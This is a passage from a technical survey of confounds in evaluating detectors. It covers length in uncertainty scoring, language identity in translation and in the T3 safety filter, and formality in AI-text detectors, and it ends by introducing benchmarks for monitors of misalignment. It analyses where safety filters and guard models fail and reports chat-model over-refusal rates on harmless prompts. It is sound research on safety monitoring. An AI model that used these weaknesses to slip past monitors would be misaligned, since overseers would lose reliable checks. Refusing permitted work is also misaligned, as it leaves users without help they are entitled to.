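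The distance results also changed between versions. In the April version, a Mahalanobis score on trajectory features had a matched AUROC of 0.605 on HateSpeech and 0.580 on ToxicChat, so neither ranking was reversed. Saghir had removed features that didn't help Mahalanobis detection. That selection requires OOD labels and favours features for which distance happens to rank OOD texts correctly, which could explain the difference. Saghir reports that the main reversal pattern in the October version persists under changes to the feature selection and to the underlying model. Still, the two versions together suggest that the direction of a ranking can depend on which features are used to compute the distance.

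This is a preprint by a single author, and nobody else seems to have repeated the experiments. The April version also contains some careless errors, such as attributing the same AUROCs to 9 features in one table and 27 in another. The models in the October version have between 360 million and 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the exact AUROCs may not carry over to larger models. The decomposition into centre and spread holds for any model because it is a mathematical identity.

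### When the grading also depends on length

Length can also distort an evaluation by affecting the labels. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) studies scores that estimate how uncertain a language model is about its answer to a question. Researchers test such a score by its AUROC for telling incorrect answers from correct ones. They often label answers as correct or incorrect automatically, for example by counting the words that an answer shares with a reference answer.

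Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model replies "The capital of France is the city of Paris". ROUGE-L (F1), a common measure of overlap, combines the share of the reply's words that match the reference (1/9) with the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply (1). The result is 0.2, well below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the correct answer is marked wrong. An uncertainty score based on the reply's unaveraged probability, which falls with length, will also tend to rate the reply as more uncertain than a plain "Paris". The score is then counted as having detected an error, although both the score and the grading responded only to length.

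Random grading errors are much less harmful. Let $p$ be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and $q$ the share of answers marked incorrect that really are incorrect. If the grading errors are independent of the uncertainty score, the formula of Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (p+q-1)\,(\text{true AUROC}-0.5)$$

With $p=q=0.9$, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. Both move towards chance, but the better score still ranks higher. But errors that depend on length raise the measured AUROC of some scores and lower that of others, so the ranking can change.

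Santilli and colleagues confirmed this with eight uncertainty scores, seven grading methods, four question sets and four models. They used answer length alone as a baseline. It was competitive with the uncertainty scores when grading relied on shared words or similar embeddings, but came last when another language model judged whether the answer matched the reference. The language models' judgements also agreed best with human judgements of 450 answers, each assessed by four annotators. So length probably did well mostly because of how the answers were graded.

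One recommendation is to use language models as judges, with some reservations. If the same model also supplies the uncertainty score, its errors as a judge may be correlated with that score. Length is only one factor that could affect both the uncertainty score and the rating of an answer. For example, an answer with rare words may get a lower probability from the model and also share fewer words with the reference.

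*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) instead finds that false answers tend to be longer and vary more in length than correct ones, and that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors. A language model judged whether the answers were correct, so word-overlap scoring can't have produced these length patterns. The models' instructions may explain some of the disagreement. Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves little room for wrong answers to be longer. If false answers are longer when models can write freely, length is evidence of error in that setting, and a better judge would not remove the correlation. Testing whether an uncertainty score adds information beyond length would then require answers of matched length as well as reliable labels.

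## Language identity as a signal in translation and in safety filtering

A change of language alters nearly every word of a text, so it is easy to detect. Whether flagging it is useful depends on what the system that receives the text can do with it. A German–English translation model can't translate Dutch, so it is useful to flag Dutch sentences. But a chatbot may answer Dutch questions well, in which case a safety filter should not block them for being in Dutch.

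### Dutch input to a German–English translator

In *Wat zei je?* (Dutch for "what did you say?"), Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) trained a translation model on 4.6 million German-English sentence pairs. They tested it on about 3,000 German news sentences as ID data and 3,000 Dutch sentences from a collection of news commentary as OOD data. Dutch shares much of its vocabulary with German, so the Dutch sentences look like plausible input to someone who doesn't speak German.

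Xiao and colleagues' score, BLEUVar, measures how much repeated translations of one sentence differ. To get different translations, they translate each sentence $N$ times with dropout left on. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network and is normally used only during training. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. Those settings should agree on sentences like those in the training data, but nothing makes them agree on other input.

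The score compares translations by BLEU, a standard measure of shared words and phrases that is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for texts with almost nothing in common:

$$\text{BLEUVar}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i}\bigl(1-\text{BLEU}(y_i,y_j)\bigr)^2$$

Three translations make six ordered pairs, so the score is $6\times 0.1^2=0.06$ if every pair has a BLEU of 0.9 and $6\times 0.9^2=4.86$ if every pair has a BLEU of 0.1. Xiao and colleagues use ten translations and multiply the result by 100, which gives a scale from 0 to 9,000.

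A German sentence about a pilot project in Nevada produced five identical sample translations and an uncertainty score of 0. A Dutch sentence about debtor countries scored 8,617, and its translations contained strings such as "rivalrivalrival". A German sentence about vegan dishes scored 3,122, even though nearly all its sample translations were acceptable, because they varied between wordings like "for everyone" and "for all". The score uses BLEU, which compares wording, so a sentence with many good translations also looks uncertain.

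On a mixture of the German and Dutch test sets, BLEUVar did much better than the model's length-adjusted probability for its translation. This may be partly because repetition can give even a nonsensical translation a fairly high probability. BLEUVar avoids this problem as long as different samples repeat different fragments.

The average scores for translations of different lengths show that length can't explain the result:

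| Length of translation | German input | Dutch input |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 2,580 | 4,772 |
| 11–20 | 1,867 | 5,388 |
| 21–30 | 1,614 | 5,580 |
| 31–40 | 1,508 | 6,039 |
| 41–50 | 1,503 | 6,706 |
| 51 or more | 2,794 | 7,043 |

The lowest Dutch average is well above the highest German one. Xiao and colleagues also suggest that the score isn't correlated with length, but that claim is too strong for the Dutch sentences, whose average rises with each step up in length.

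They also used length itself as a score. They ranked the German test sentences from shortest to longest, kept the first part of the list, and measured the quality of those translations by their BLEU against a human translation (here on a scale of 0 to 100):

| Share of sentences kept | Shortest first | Random choice | Lowest BLEUVar first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29.62 | 32.06 | 42.87 |
| 30% | 31.48 | 31.93 | 41.28 |
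| 40% | 32.38 | 32.26 | 39.39 |

Length did worse than random choice at 20% and 30%, and very slightly better at 40%. Length is a weak competitor here because the model is most uncertain about both the shortest and the longest German sentences, which a ranking from short to long can't capture. The test also contains no Dutch, so it doesn't measure the ability to tell the two languages apart. The last column gives a more useful result: within German, BLEUVar picks out the sentences that the model translates well, which a program that only identifies languages could not do.

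The Dutch test sentences also come from news commentary, while the other test set contains news. This difference probably doesn't explain the high Dutch scores, because the training data included German news commentary. If anything, the shared genre should have lowered the scores.

Flagging a Dutch sentence is therefore correct, both because the input is different and because the translation will be bad. Xiao and colleagues say they aren't trying to solve language detection, though a language identifier would probably separate these two sets just as well. The two methods would give different results if the model were also trained on Dutch. The identifier would still flag Dutch, while BLEUVar should fall as the translations became more similar to each other.

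### How T3 measures typicality

Trust The Typical, or T3, is the safety filter of Ganguly and colleagues that models safe prompts and treats departures from them as threats. It embeds each text with three encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and scales the embeddings to length one. It then draws a ball around each reference text that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference. Each incoming text also gets a ball, which reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other incoming texts. Four features follow for each encoder:

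- *Precision* is 1 if the incoming text lies inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- *Density* is the number of reference balls that contain the incoming text, divided by $k$ times the number of reference texts.
- *Recall* is the share of reference texts that lie inside the incoming text's own ball.
- *Coverage* is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference text, and 0 otherwise.

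The three encoders give twelve numbers per text. T3 fits a model to the numbers from safe texts. The model is either a Gaussian mixture (a sum of bell curves) or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the safe examples. A text whose numbers are improbable under this model gets a high anomaly score.

Recall and coverage depend on which other texts T3 scores at the same time. In a simple example with $k=1$, four reference texts are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and an incoming text is at 10. The ball around the incoming text extends to the nearest other text being scored. If that text is at 10.5, the ball has a radius of 0.5 and contains no reference text, so recall and coverage are both 0. If it is at −10, the radius is 20 and the ball contains all four reference texts, so both features are 1 for the same incoming text.

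T3 relies heavily on recall and coverage. In a test on four benchmarks, its FPR95 was between 0.1% and 3.9% with those two features alone, and between 20.8% and 34.9% with precision and density alone. The texts in a benchmark often resemble one another, which makes their nearest-neighbour balls small. AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, may be an example. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.272 on it, which is worse than chance, while T3 reached 0.968. Both values would make sense if the instructions formed a tight cluster close to the centre of the reference data, with one another as nearest neighbours. A single attack among ordinary prompts would have no such neighbours and might be harder to detect.

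The mathematical case for T3 concerns differences between distributions, whatever their cause. Ganguly and colleagues prove that, for large samples, the average coverage of incoming texts approaches

$$1-\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda k\,r(y)}\right]$$

Here $r(y)$ is how common texts like $y$ are in the reference relative to the incoming texts, and $\lambda$ is the number of reference texts divided by the number of incoming ones. The value is highest when the two distributions match.

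Suppose the reference is 75% English and 25% Spanish, and the incoming prompts are all harmless and split evenly between the two languages. If the encoders keep the languages apart and nothing else differs, $r$ is 1.5 for English prompts and 0.5 for Spanish ones. With $\lambda k=1$, expected coverage is 0.78 for English and 0.39 for Spanish. The average is 0.585, compared with 0.632 when the distributions match. The theorem guarantees that coverage responds to this harmless change, just as it does for attacks.

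### The 2.0% on OffensEval

Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 with the one-class SVM separates offensive social media posts in the OffensEval dataset from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.994 and an FPR95 of 2.0%. They call this FPR95 a 37-fold reduction over the best baseline, which they take to be the safety model DuoGuard, at 75.2%. But their results also include two baselines with lower rates, PolyGuard at 53.2% and the Perspective API, a commercial toxicity service, at 51.7%. Compared with the Perspective API, the reduction is about 26-fold.

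The 2.0% may not be a false-alarm rate. Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as a share of the safe prompts, but the values from their smaller tests match shares of the harmful prompts instead. The OR-Bench test used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, and its FPR95 was 22.17%. That matches 133 of 600, but no whole number of prompts out of 1,500 gives 22.17%. In another test, with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, the value was 4.35%, which matches 2 of 46 but no whole number out of 250.

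So the values appear to be the percentage of harmful texts that pass the filter when it accepts 95% of safe ones. If the same holds for OffensEval, 2.0% of offensive posts pass at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of safe prompts. That would still be a strong result, but it wouldn't support the claim that T3 cuts false alarms to 2.0%. The AUROC is the same under either reading.

A larger problem is that the harmful and safe texts come from different sources. The harmful texts are social media posts, and the safe ones are held-out prompts from collections of instructions for AI assistants, such as Alpaca and Dolly. A detector that only recognised social media posts would do just as well. OffensEval also contains posts that annotators judged inoffensive, so scoring those with the same detector would directly test whether it detects harm or only social media posts.

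Other tests have the same mismatch. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.998 on violations of human resources policy, but a harmless question about parental leave might look just as unusual compared with general instructions. The safety dataset WildGuardMix includes harmless prompts, but Ganguly and colleagues took the safe half of the WildGuardMix test from their usual collections. They also counted all adversarial WildGuardMix prompts as harmful, even those that asked for nothing harmful.

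They did run one test in which both sides came from the same source. It used hh-rlhf, a dataset of paired chatbot replies in which people preferred one reply to the other. Every method they tried, including T3, had an AUROC of about 0.5. Their explanation is that the preferred replies also contain profanity and often differ from the rejected ones by very little. That is plausible, so the failure doesn't prove that T3 relies on source elsewhere. (Their appendix also lists hh-rlhf as one of four sources for the safe reference, although the main text lists only the other three and says that the reference contains nothing toxic.)

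### Fourteen languages and no harmless comparison

Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on toxic texts in fourteen languages from the RTP-LX benchmark. The AUROC of the SVM version ranged from 0.977 for Russian to 0.982 for Portuguese. On XSafety, which has harmful prompts in nine languages, the mixture version scored between 0.947 and 0.960. They conclude that harmful content leaves a "language-agnostic geometric signature" in the embeddings, and that a filter trained on English needs no adjustment for other languages.

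Stable results don't clearly support this, because the safe and harmful texts also came from different sources. Every harmful text came from a benchmark, and every safe one from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with an assistant. Ganguly and colleagues report no separate test on harmless prompts in each language.

Consider a score that depends only on language and gives every Japanese text 1 and every English text 0. With 100 harmless English prompts and 100 harmful Japanese texts, the Japanese text gets the higher score in all 10,000 pairs, and the AUROC is 1.0. Now replace half of the harmless prompts with Japanese ones. The harmful text still wins the 5,000 pairs with an English prompt, but it only ties in the other 5,000:

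$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{5{,}000+0.5\times 5{,}000}{10{,}000}=0.75$$

If all the texts are Japanese, a score based only on language is the same for every text, so its AUROC is 0.5. Any threshold that flags the harmful Japanese texts also flags every harmless Japanese prompt.

A score could equally depend only on source, and recognise texts from the benchmark whatever their language. The possible comparisons would then come out as follows:

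| Texts compared | Language only | Source only | Harm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts and English benchmark texts | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| English prompts and Japanese benchmark texts | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half-Japanese prompts and Japanese benchmark texts | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Japanese prompts and Japanese benchmark texts | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Harmless and harmful Japanese texts from one source | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

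If the safe prompts were in English, T3's results on RTP-LX correspond to the first two rows, with 0.980 for English and 0.982 for Japanese. The English value rules out a score that depends on language alone, but not one that rises for any text that is not in English or is unlike a request to an assistant. Such a score would do well in all fourteen languages and still flag harmless questions in Japanese. The test therefore doesn't show whether T3 would accept those questions, and it isn't evidence that T3 relies on language.

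The safe prompts in the multilingual tests may not all have been English. Ganguly and colleagues used 30,000 prompts from OpenAssistant, whose conversations volunteers wrote in many languages, and they mention no selection by language. If the sample included prompts in other languages, the test was harder than separating English from other languages, which would make T3's results stronger. But it would also contradict their statement that T3 was fitted only to English. False alarm rates for the safe prompts in each language would help settle both points.

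A variant of T3 gives some evidence that language affects the embeddings. In this variant, a language model wrote a short safety analysis of each prompt, and T3 embedded the analysis together with the prompt. With the mixture model, the AUROC on RTP-LX fell from 0.955 to 0.907 for English but rose to at least 0.970 for every other language. Ganguly and colleagues found that the language model often wrote its labels in the language of the prompt, which made the embeddings less consistent. That could help explain why harmful texts in other languages became easier to detect than English ones. The published version of T3 doesn't include these analyses, so the effect may be weaker in that version.

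### Borderline prompts and multilingual encoders as replies

T3 also did well on OR-Bench, with an AUROC of 0.934 using the SVM and 0.911 using the mixture. OR-Bench's safe prompts sound dangerous enough that chatbots often refuse them. Both the safe and toxic prompts come from this one benchmark, so a difference in source is much less likely to explain the result than it is for OffensEval. This is probably the best evidence that T3 can detect something closer to harm.

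Ganguly and colleagues refitted T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's safe prompts for the OR-Bench test. The result shows that a filter can learn to accept borderline prompts if its reference data contains many of them. It doesn't show that the filter fitted to ordinary instructions would accept them. Because OR-Bench is in English, the test also can't show whether a prompt's language affects the filter's decisions. T3 did only slightly better than DuoGuard, which reached an AUROC of 0.931 without refitting.

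A second reply is that if an encoder gives a sentence and its translation nearly the same embedding, a harmless Japanese prompt will lie close to harmless English ones and T3 will accept it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for 46 languages, provides some evidence that the multilingual encoder BGE-M3 can match meaning across languages. The classifier's developers used language models to translate harmful prompts, and the models sometimes refused in the target language. To find these refusals, the developers compared each output with sixteen standard refusal phrases by the cosine similarity of their BGE-M3 embeddings. Refusals in other languages scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and real translations between 0.40 and 0.61.

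That is a wide gap, but refusals are short and formulaic, and some of the sixteen phrases were not in English. T3's features also depend on which texts are the nearest neighbours, so despite high similarity, even a small shift between languages can matter if the texts within each language lie closer together. The third encoder, E5-Large-v2, was built for English, so its four features may treat text in other languages quite differently.

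Research on the internal states of chat models also gives some reason to doubt that harm has the same signature in every language. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into separate features. At one layer of a Llama model, the top five harm features for English and the top five for Hindi did not overlap. This comparison covers only five features per language, and an encoder trained to match sentences across languages may represent harm differently from a chat model. The finding therefore doesn't refute T3's claim, but it is a reason to test the claim in each language.

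### False alarms on harmless foreign prompts

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a safety filter that used language as a shortcut. An early version of the training data included translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. The developers fixed this by translating each harmful prompt together with a harmless one on the same topic, so that both labels occurred in every language.

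T3 can't acquire the shortcut in this way, because it never learns from harmful examples. It could still flag the Chinese sentence if its reference contains few similar texts. Adding harmless Chinese prompts to the reference would address this, but the claim that T3 needs no multilingual data would then no longer hold.

When language models translate prompts, they tend to turn slang and fragments into tidy, formal sentences. The HaloGuard developers warn that a classifier can then use this formality as a shortcut for predicting the label, so they instructed the translating model to identify each prompt's tone and then preserve it. A test of T3 on harmless prompts translated from English would need similar care, since real users write less neatly.

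Several recent studies measure how often safety systems reject harmless prompts in different languages. *BabelSafe* (2026) reports false positive rates for eleven multilingual guardrails, but compares those rates only among systems that catch at least half of the harmful prompts. The restriction is sensible because a filter that flags almost nothing will have few false positives in any language.

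Other studies cover refusals by chat models, which differ from detector flags but raise the same measurement problems. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), three chat models refused 20.8%, 10.3% and 6.4% of harmless English prompts that closely resembled harmful ones. A 10% refusal rate on similar Hindi prompts would be lower than the first model's English rate but higher than the third's, so the rate in another language has to be compared with the same system's English rate.

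The choice of harmless prompts also affects measured refusal rates. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that selects prompts close to the point where a model starts to refuse, which raised refusal rates in every language and model tested. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) had only 50 usable harmless prompts, too few to tell whether the language effects it found were specific to harmful content. With 50 prompts, a measured refusal rate of 10% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

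These figures can't replace a test of T3, because chat models and trained guardrails learn from examples of harmful requests. A filter can also work without modelling safe text. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) uses multilingual embeddings to compare each incoming prompt with a fixed list of English jailbreak prompts, and flags those that are similar. The method worked reliably on some benchmarks but less well on others, where the prompts differed more from the list. If its encoder separates languages, the resulting error is the opposite of the one that threatens T3. A harmless Japanese prompt would look even less like the English attacks and pass, but a Japanese translation of a listed attack might pass too.

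## Writing style and the flagging of human prose as machine-generated

Detectors of machine-generated text classify authorship from the text alone. Formal human prose and chatbot output can share regular grammar, common words and predictable sentences, so a detector that responds to style may flag a careful writer's work as machine-generated.

Most of these detectors are classifiers trained on labelled human and machine texts. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) treats the task as OOD detection instead. It uses machine text as the in-distribution reference and counts anything far from it as human. A flag therefore clears the writer instead of accusing them, and a human writer is falsely accused when the detector fails to flag their text.

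### Machine text as the reference

Zeng and colleagues argue that human writing is too varied for any training sample to represent, while machine text comes from a few models with similar writing patterns. A classifier trained on both may learn the particular human texts in its sample and fail on other human texts.

They support this with a theorem. Let $q_H$ be the share of texts that are human, and let $D$ measure how far real human writing departs from the training sample (the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence). Then some classifier exists whose loss is only $\Delta$ above the minimum on the training distribution, but on real texts exceeds the minimum by at least

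$$q_H\,(D+1)\,\Delta$$

Suppose one kind of writing makes up 20% of real human text but 99% of the human training sample. Then $D+1 = 0.2^2/0.99 + 0.8^2/0.01 \approx 64$, and if half of all texts are human, the excess loss is 32 times larger on real texts. The theorem guarantees that such a classifier exists, but not that training would produce it. It also assumes that the odds of machine against human authorship for any given text are the same in the training sample as in real text. All other writing makes up 80% of real human text but only 1% of the human sample, so under this assumption it must also be 80 times more common in real machine text than in the machine sample. The theorem therefore concerns unrepresentative samples in general, and gives no reason to model machine text rather than human text.

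The choice of machine text as the reference needs support from measurements. In one set of embeddings, the average cosine distance was 0.301 between machine texts and 0.475 between human texts. But the average distance between the two groups was 1.605, so their vectors pointed in largely opposite directions. The encoder had probably already learned to separate them, which makes these distances weak evidence of how varied the texts were to begin with. A better test tried each group as the reference. A one-class detector had an AUROC of 0.938 with machine text as the reference, but only 0.696 with human text.

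The main method, DeepSVDD, computes a fixed centre $c$ from the embeddings of machine texts and trains the encoder $\phi$ to bring those texts closer to it. The score is the distance $\lVert\phi(x)-c\rVert$. Zeng and colleagues also tried HRN, which trains a one-class model for each family of generators, and an energy score from a classifier that tells generators apart. All three full versions add a contrastive loss that pushes human and machine embeddings apart, so they do learn from human examples. These are the AUROCs for DeepSVDD and for an ordinary binary classifier:

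| Dataset | Contents | Binary classifier | DeepSVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFake | 27 generators, ten domains | 0.890 | 0.983 |
| M4, multilingual part | Eight generators, nine languages | 0.846 | 0.964 |
| RAID | Eleven generators, with some texts altered to evade detection | 0.845 | 0.947 |

The binary classifier may have been a weak baseline. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on MAGE, which appears to be DeepFake under a later name, with the same ten domains and 27 generators. Its AUROC was 0.982, nearly the same as DeepSVDD's, although their RoBERTa was larger. DeepSVDD without the contrastive loss reached only about 0.938. So good detection on this dataset doesn't require a one-class method, and much of DeepSVDD's performance depends on human examples.

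Zeng and colleagues also report an FPR95 of 8.9% on DeepFake. They call machine text the positive class in one place, but elsewhere they interpret a high FPR95 as machine text being mistaken for human text. Under the second interpretation, the detector misses 8.9% of machine texts at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts.

### Formal essays and high-temperature output

In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Alexander Smirnov studies detectors trained on both human and machine text. The main English experiment used ELECTRA, a pretrained text encoder, fine-tuned as a detector. It compared 600 formal essays by native English writers with 90 texts that a language model had generated at high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. With length controlled, the detector gave the median essay a 0.995 probability of being machine-generated, while its scores for the machine texts clustered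 around 0.105.

High-temperature output is an unusual comparison for human essays. At low temperature, machine text scored 0.92 on average, so the detector does recognise more typical output. The experiment is good evidence that the score depends on predictability, but it doesn't show that detectors generally score human essays higher than machine text.

The share of essays flagged depends heavily on the detector's threshold. At its default threshold, ELECTRA flagged 70% of the formal essays and 33.5% of *New York Times* articles. With a threshold chosen to catch 90% of machine text from familiar sources, it flagged only 5.5% of the essays. But catching 90% of text from generators absent from training required a threshold that flagged 69% of formal human writing. An operator who recalibrates on familiar machine text may therefore nearly eliminate these false flags, but they may return if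 the threshold is reset to catch text from a new model.

Detectors may flag formal human prose partly because of their training data. Much of the human text in HC3, the collection of human and ChatGPT answers that Smirnov used as the main reference, is informal. A classifier could learn from such data that formality indicates a machine, much as the bird classifiers learned to rely on water. To separate formality from predictability, Smirnov varied the register and temperature of generated texts independently. Predictability affected the score 2.6 to 8.6 times as much as formality did, depending on the detector, but formality still had a small effect.

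The most effective remedy, adding a few dozen formal human examples, also suggests that the training data matter. It reduced the false flags of a simple classifier on frozen embeddings without making it worse on new generators. But adding examples from one group of writers could increase false flags for another. Six families of corrections failed to achieve both fairness to formal writers and detection of new generators, and Smirnov concludes that the two goals conflict. The supporting proofs rest on the assumption that the score for human text depends on a single direction in the embeddings, so they don't rule out a detector that uses other information which also transfers to new generators.

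Not all existing detectors over-flag formal prose. Four of the six published detectors that Smirnov compared on texts of matched length did. Among scores that need no training, plain likelihood ranked formal human texts as more machine-like than informal ones 67.5% of the time. The figures were 32.8% for Fast-DetectGPT and 45.4% for Binoculars, which both correct for how predictable a text is expected to be.

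### What internal typicality measures

Smirnov attributes the false flags to *internal typicality*, a text's position along one direction in an encoder's embedding space. The direction, $d$, separates human texts that a reference language model finds predictable from those it finds surprising. A text with embedding $h(x)$ then has typicality

$$s(x)=h(x)\cdot d$$

If the direction is $d=(0.6,0.8)$, a text embedded at $(2,1)$ has a typicality of 2.0 and a text embedded at $(1,-0.5)$ has a typicality of 0.2. Perplexity helps find the direction, but a new text's typicality depends only on its embedding, so two texts with the same perplexity under GPT-2 can have different typicalities. The direction already exists in the pretrained encoder. According to Smirnov, fine-tuning mostly makes the detector more sensitive to it.

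To separate the effects of typicality and perplexity, Smirnov compared human and machine texts matched on one measure at a time. Matching on internal typicality lowered the AUROC on new generators from 0.85 to 0.58, while matching on perplexity lowered it only to 0.83. Perplexity under GPT-2 stopped predicting the detector's score once the texts had similar lengths, but internal typicality remained a strong predictor.

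The matching result could be partly circular. If the typicality direction is close to the one that separates human from machine text, matching on typicality removes the difference the detector needs. Smirnov replies that typicality is nearly at right angles to a linear estimate of the detector's decision, with a cosine of 0.103. But the paper also gives a cosine of about 0.79 between typicality and ELECTRA's decision direction, to explain why removing typicality changes that detector's scores. The two figures may come from different ways of estimating the decision, but they can't both be used to settle whether the result is circular.

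An editing experiment avoids this difficulty. Light grammar corrections to essays by non-native writers raised their machine probability by 0.15 to 0.21, while edits to clean news articles had almost no effect. The change in the text, rather than the act of editing, seems to have raised the score. Correcting mistakes can therefore make a student more likely to be accused of using AI.

### Replications in Chinese and Python, and an inconclusive French test

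For Chinese, Smirnov fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, on the Chinese part of HC3. At the default threshold, the detector flagged 14.5% of formal native texts, taken from Wikipedia, and 1.8% of informal ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it flagged 26.9% of the formal texts, and 27.6% after length matching, so length doesn't explain the difference. But Wikipedia articles differ from informal writing in subject and layout as well as formality.

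Matching formal and informal texts on internal typicality removed 88.5% of the gap in false flags, while matching them on perplexity removed 0.7%. Matching on typicality still removed 79.0% of the gap after Smirnov took out the part of typicality that overlapped with the detector's decision direction. This is better evidence against circularity than the English cosine of 0.103, because it measures how much of the effect remains without the overlap.

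The code replication used CodeBERT, an encoder for programming languages, on Python functions. At matched length, the detector flagged human functions that follow common conventions as machine-generated 1.9 to 2.5 times more often than atypical ones. The effect appeared only when the training data came from the newer of two generators, whose code was more typical. This fits the general explanation, but it also means the bias depends on the generator used for training.

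Neither replication reproduced the whole English result. In both, detectors could still recognise new generators after matching on typicality, so other cues must have helped. A French test was inconclusive because the available informal texts produced a detector that barely worked. The claim about languages other than English therefore rests only on the Chinese evidence.

### Whether one-class detectors inherit the problem

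All of Smirnov's results on internal typicality concern classifiers trained on labelled human and machine texts. The experiments don't include a one-class detector. Zeng and colleagues test one-class methods but don't compare false accusations between formal and informal writers.

Their results by domain show no obvious penalty for formal prose. DeepSVDD's AUROC was 0.987 on scientific writing and 0.977 on news, compared with 0.972 on Yelp reviews. However, they trained a separate model for each domain. A single detector with one threshold could separate human from machine text well within every domain and still wrongly flag far more human-written scientific text than human-written reviews.

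Suppose such a detector treats any text within 2 units of the centre as machine-written. Informal human texts lie 5 units away on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and formal ones lie 2.5 units away, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the distances in both groups follow bell curves, the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of informal texts and 16% of formal ones. If one human text in ten is formal, it wrongly flags only 1.7% of human texts overall.

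A purely one-class detector probably inherits the problem, because its training draws machine texts towards the centre but has no term that keeps similar human texts away. If the pretrained encoder already places formal prose near machine text, the two may move together. Smirnov's comparison of frozen and fine-tuned classifiers also suggests this. The classifier on frozen embeddings distinguished machine text from the formal essays with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.97 for the fine-tuned detector, so a suitable encoder alone was not enough to protect formal writers.

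The full version of DeepSVDD may do better because its contrastive loss uses labelled human examples, including news and scientific text. Any improvement might not extend to kinds of formal prose missing from the training data.

### How scores fall across benchmarks

Both groups of detectors must eventually score human writing from unfamiliar sources. Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa classifiers on one benchmark each and tested them on the others. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of machine texts caught when 1% of human texts are wrongly flagged:

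| Trained on | IntelLabs (peer reviews) | MAGE (mixed domains) | FAID (academic writing) | MIRAGE (mixed domains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 / 99.9% | 0.533 / 3.4% | 0.785 / 34.0% | 0.752 / 26.2% |
| MAGE | 0.931 / 52.9% | 0.982 / 80.1% | 0.718 / 3.8% | 0.787 / 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949 / 83.2% | 0.551 / 3.5% | 0.997 / 92.4% | 0.828 / 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995 / 89.1% | 0.605 / 11.9% | 0.920 / 4.2% | 0.976 / 78.4% |

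The classifier trained on MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of the machine texts at the threshold that flags 1% of human texts. The highest-scoring 1% of human texts must therefore have scored above nearly 96% of the machine texts. Even these catch rates are optimistic for an operator, who would need labelled human texts from the new source to set the threshold.

In a milder test, Shen and colleagues trained a detector on nine MAGE domains and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for every domain. The average AUROC was still 0.934, but the detector assigned 60.4% of the human texts a machine probability of at least 0.95. AUROC can stay high because a human text at 0.97 ranks below a machine text at 0.999, but any ordinary threshold would flag both.

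Formality doesn't explain the pattern across domains. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifiers caught 27.4% of machine texts in news but 72.0% in scientific writing. Adding training data from other benchmarks didn't reliably help. On FAID, the best classifier trained on a mixture reached an AUROC of 0.828, below the 0.920 of the one trained only on MIRAGE.

Zeng and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.979 for DeepSVDD on unseen DeepFake domains, against 0.765 for an earlier trained detector. DeepSVDD's advantage appears smaller against the ordinary classifier, which scored 0.934, although the two studies may have divided the domains differently. On text from unseen generators, DeepSVDD's AUROC fell to 0.934.

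Some false accusations have causes other than style. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) finds that detectors trained on English wrongly accuse Kazakh writers, and that detectors fine-tuned on Kazakh flag short human texts. It attributes most of these errors to thresholds never calibrated on local writing, a length gap in the training data, and script. Operators can correct these causes more easily than a general tendency to flag predictable prose. But about a third of the sampled human passages were defective, so the measured error rates may not apply to clean student writing.

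A text's source can also indicate whether a human or a machine wrote it. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, assembled 1,882 Russian documents and found that a classifier given only each document's source had a median AUROC of 1.0. A detector could therefore succeed on that collection without using style. Kirichenko then compared texts that the same model had written for the same task under differently worded instructions. The wording changed all four machine-likeness scores, but one moved in the opposite direction from the other three. In another test, removing the emphasis markers left every word intact but changed how the software divided headings from prose, and the verdict changed from a confident "machine" to "human".

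## Safety monitors that meet unfamiliar failures

Many chatbots run alongside a guard model, a classifier that reads each conversation and estimates how likely it is to be unsafe. A guard model learns from labelled examples, so its training covers only failures that somebody has already thought of. An OOD detector needs no examples of failure and might catch some that nobody anticipated, but it will also flag harmless conversations that are unusual. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) and measures how well the two work together.

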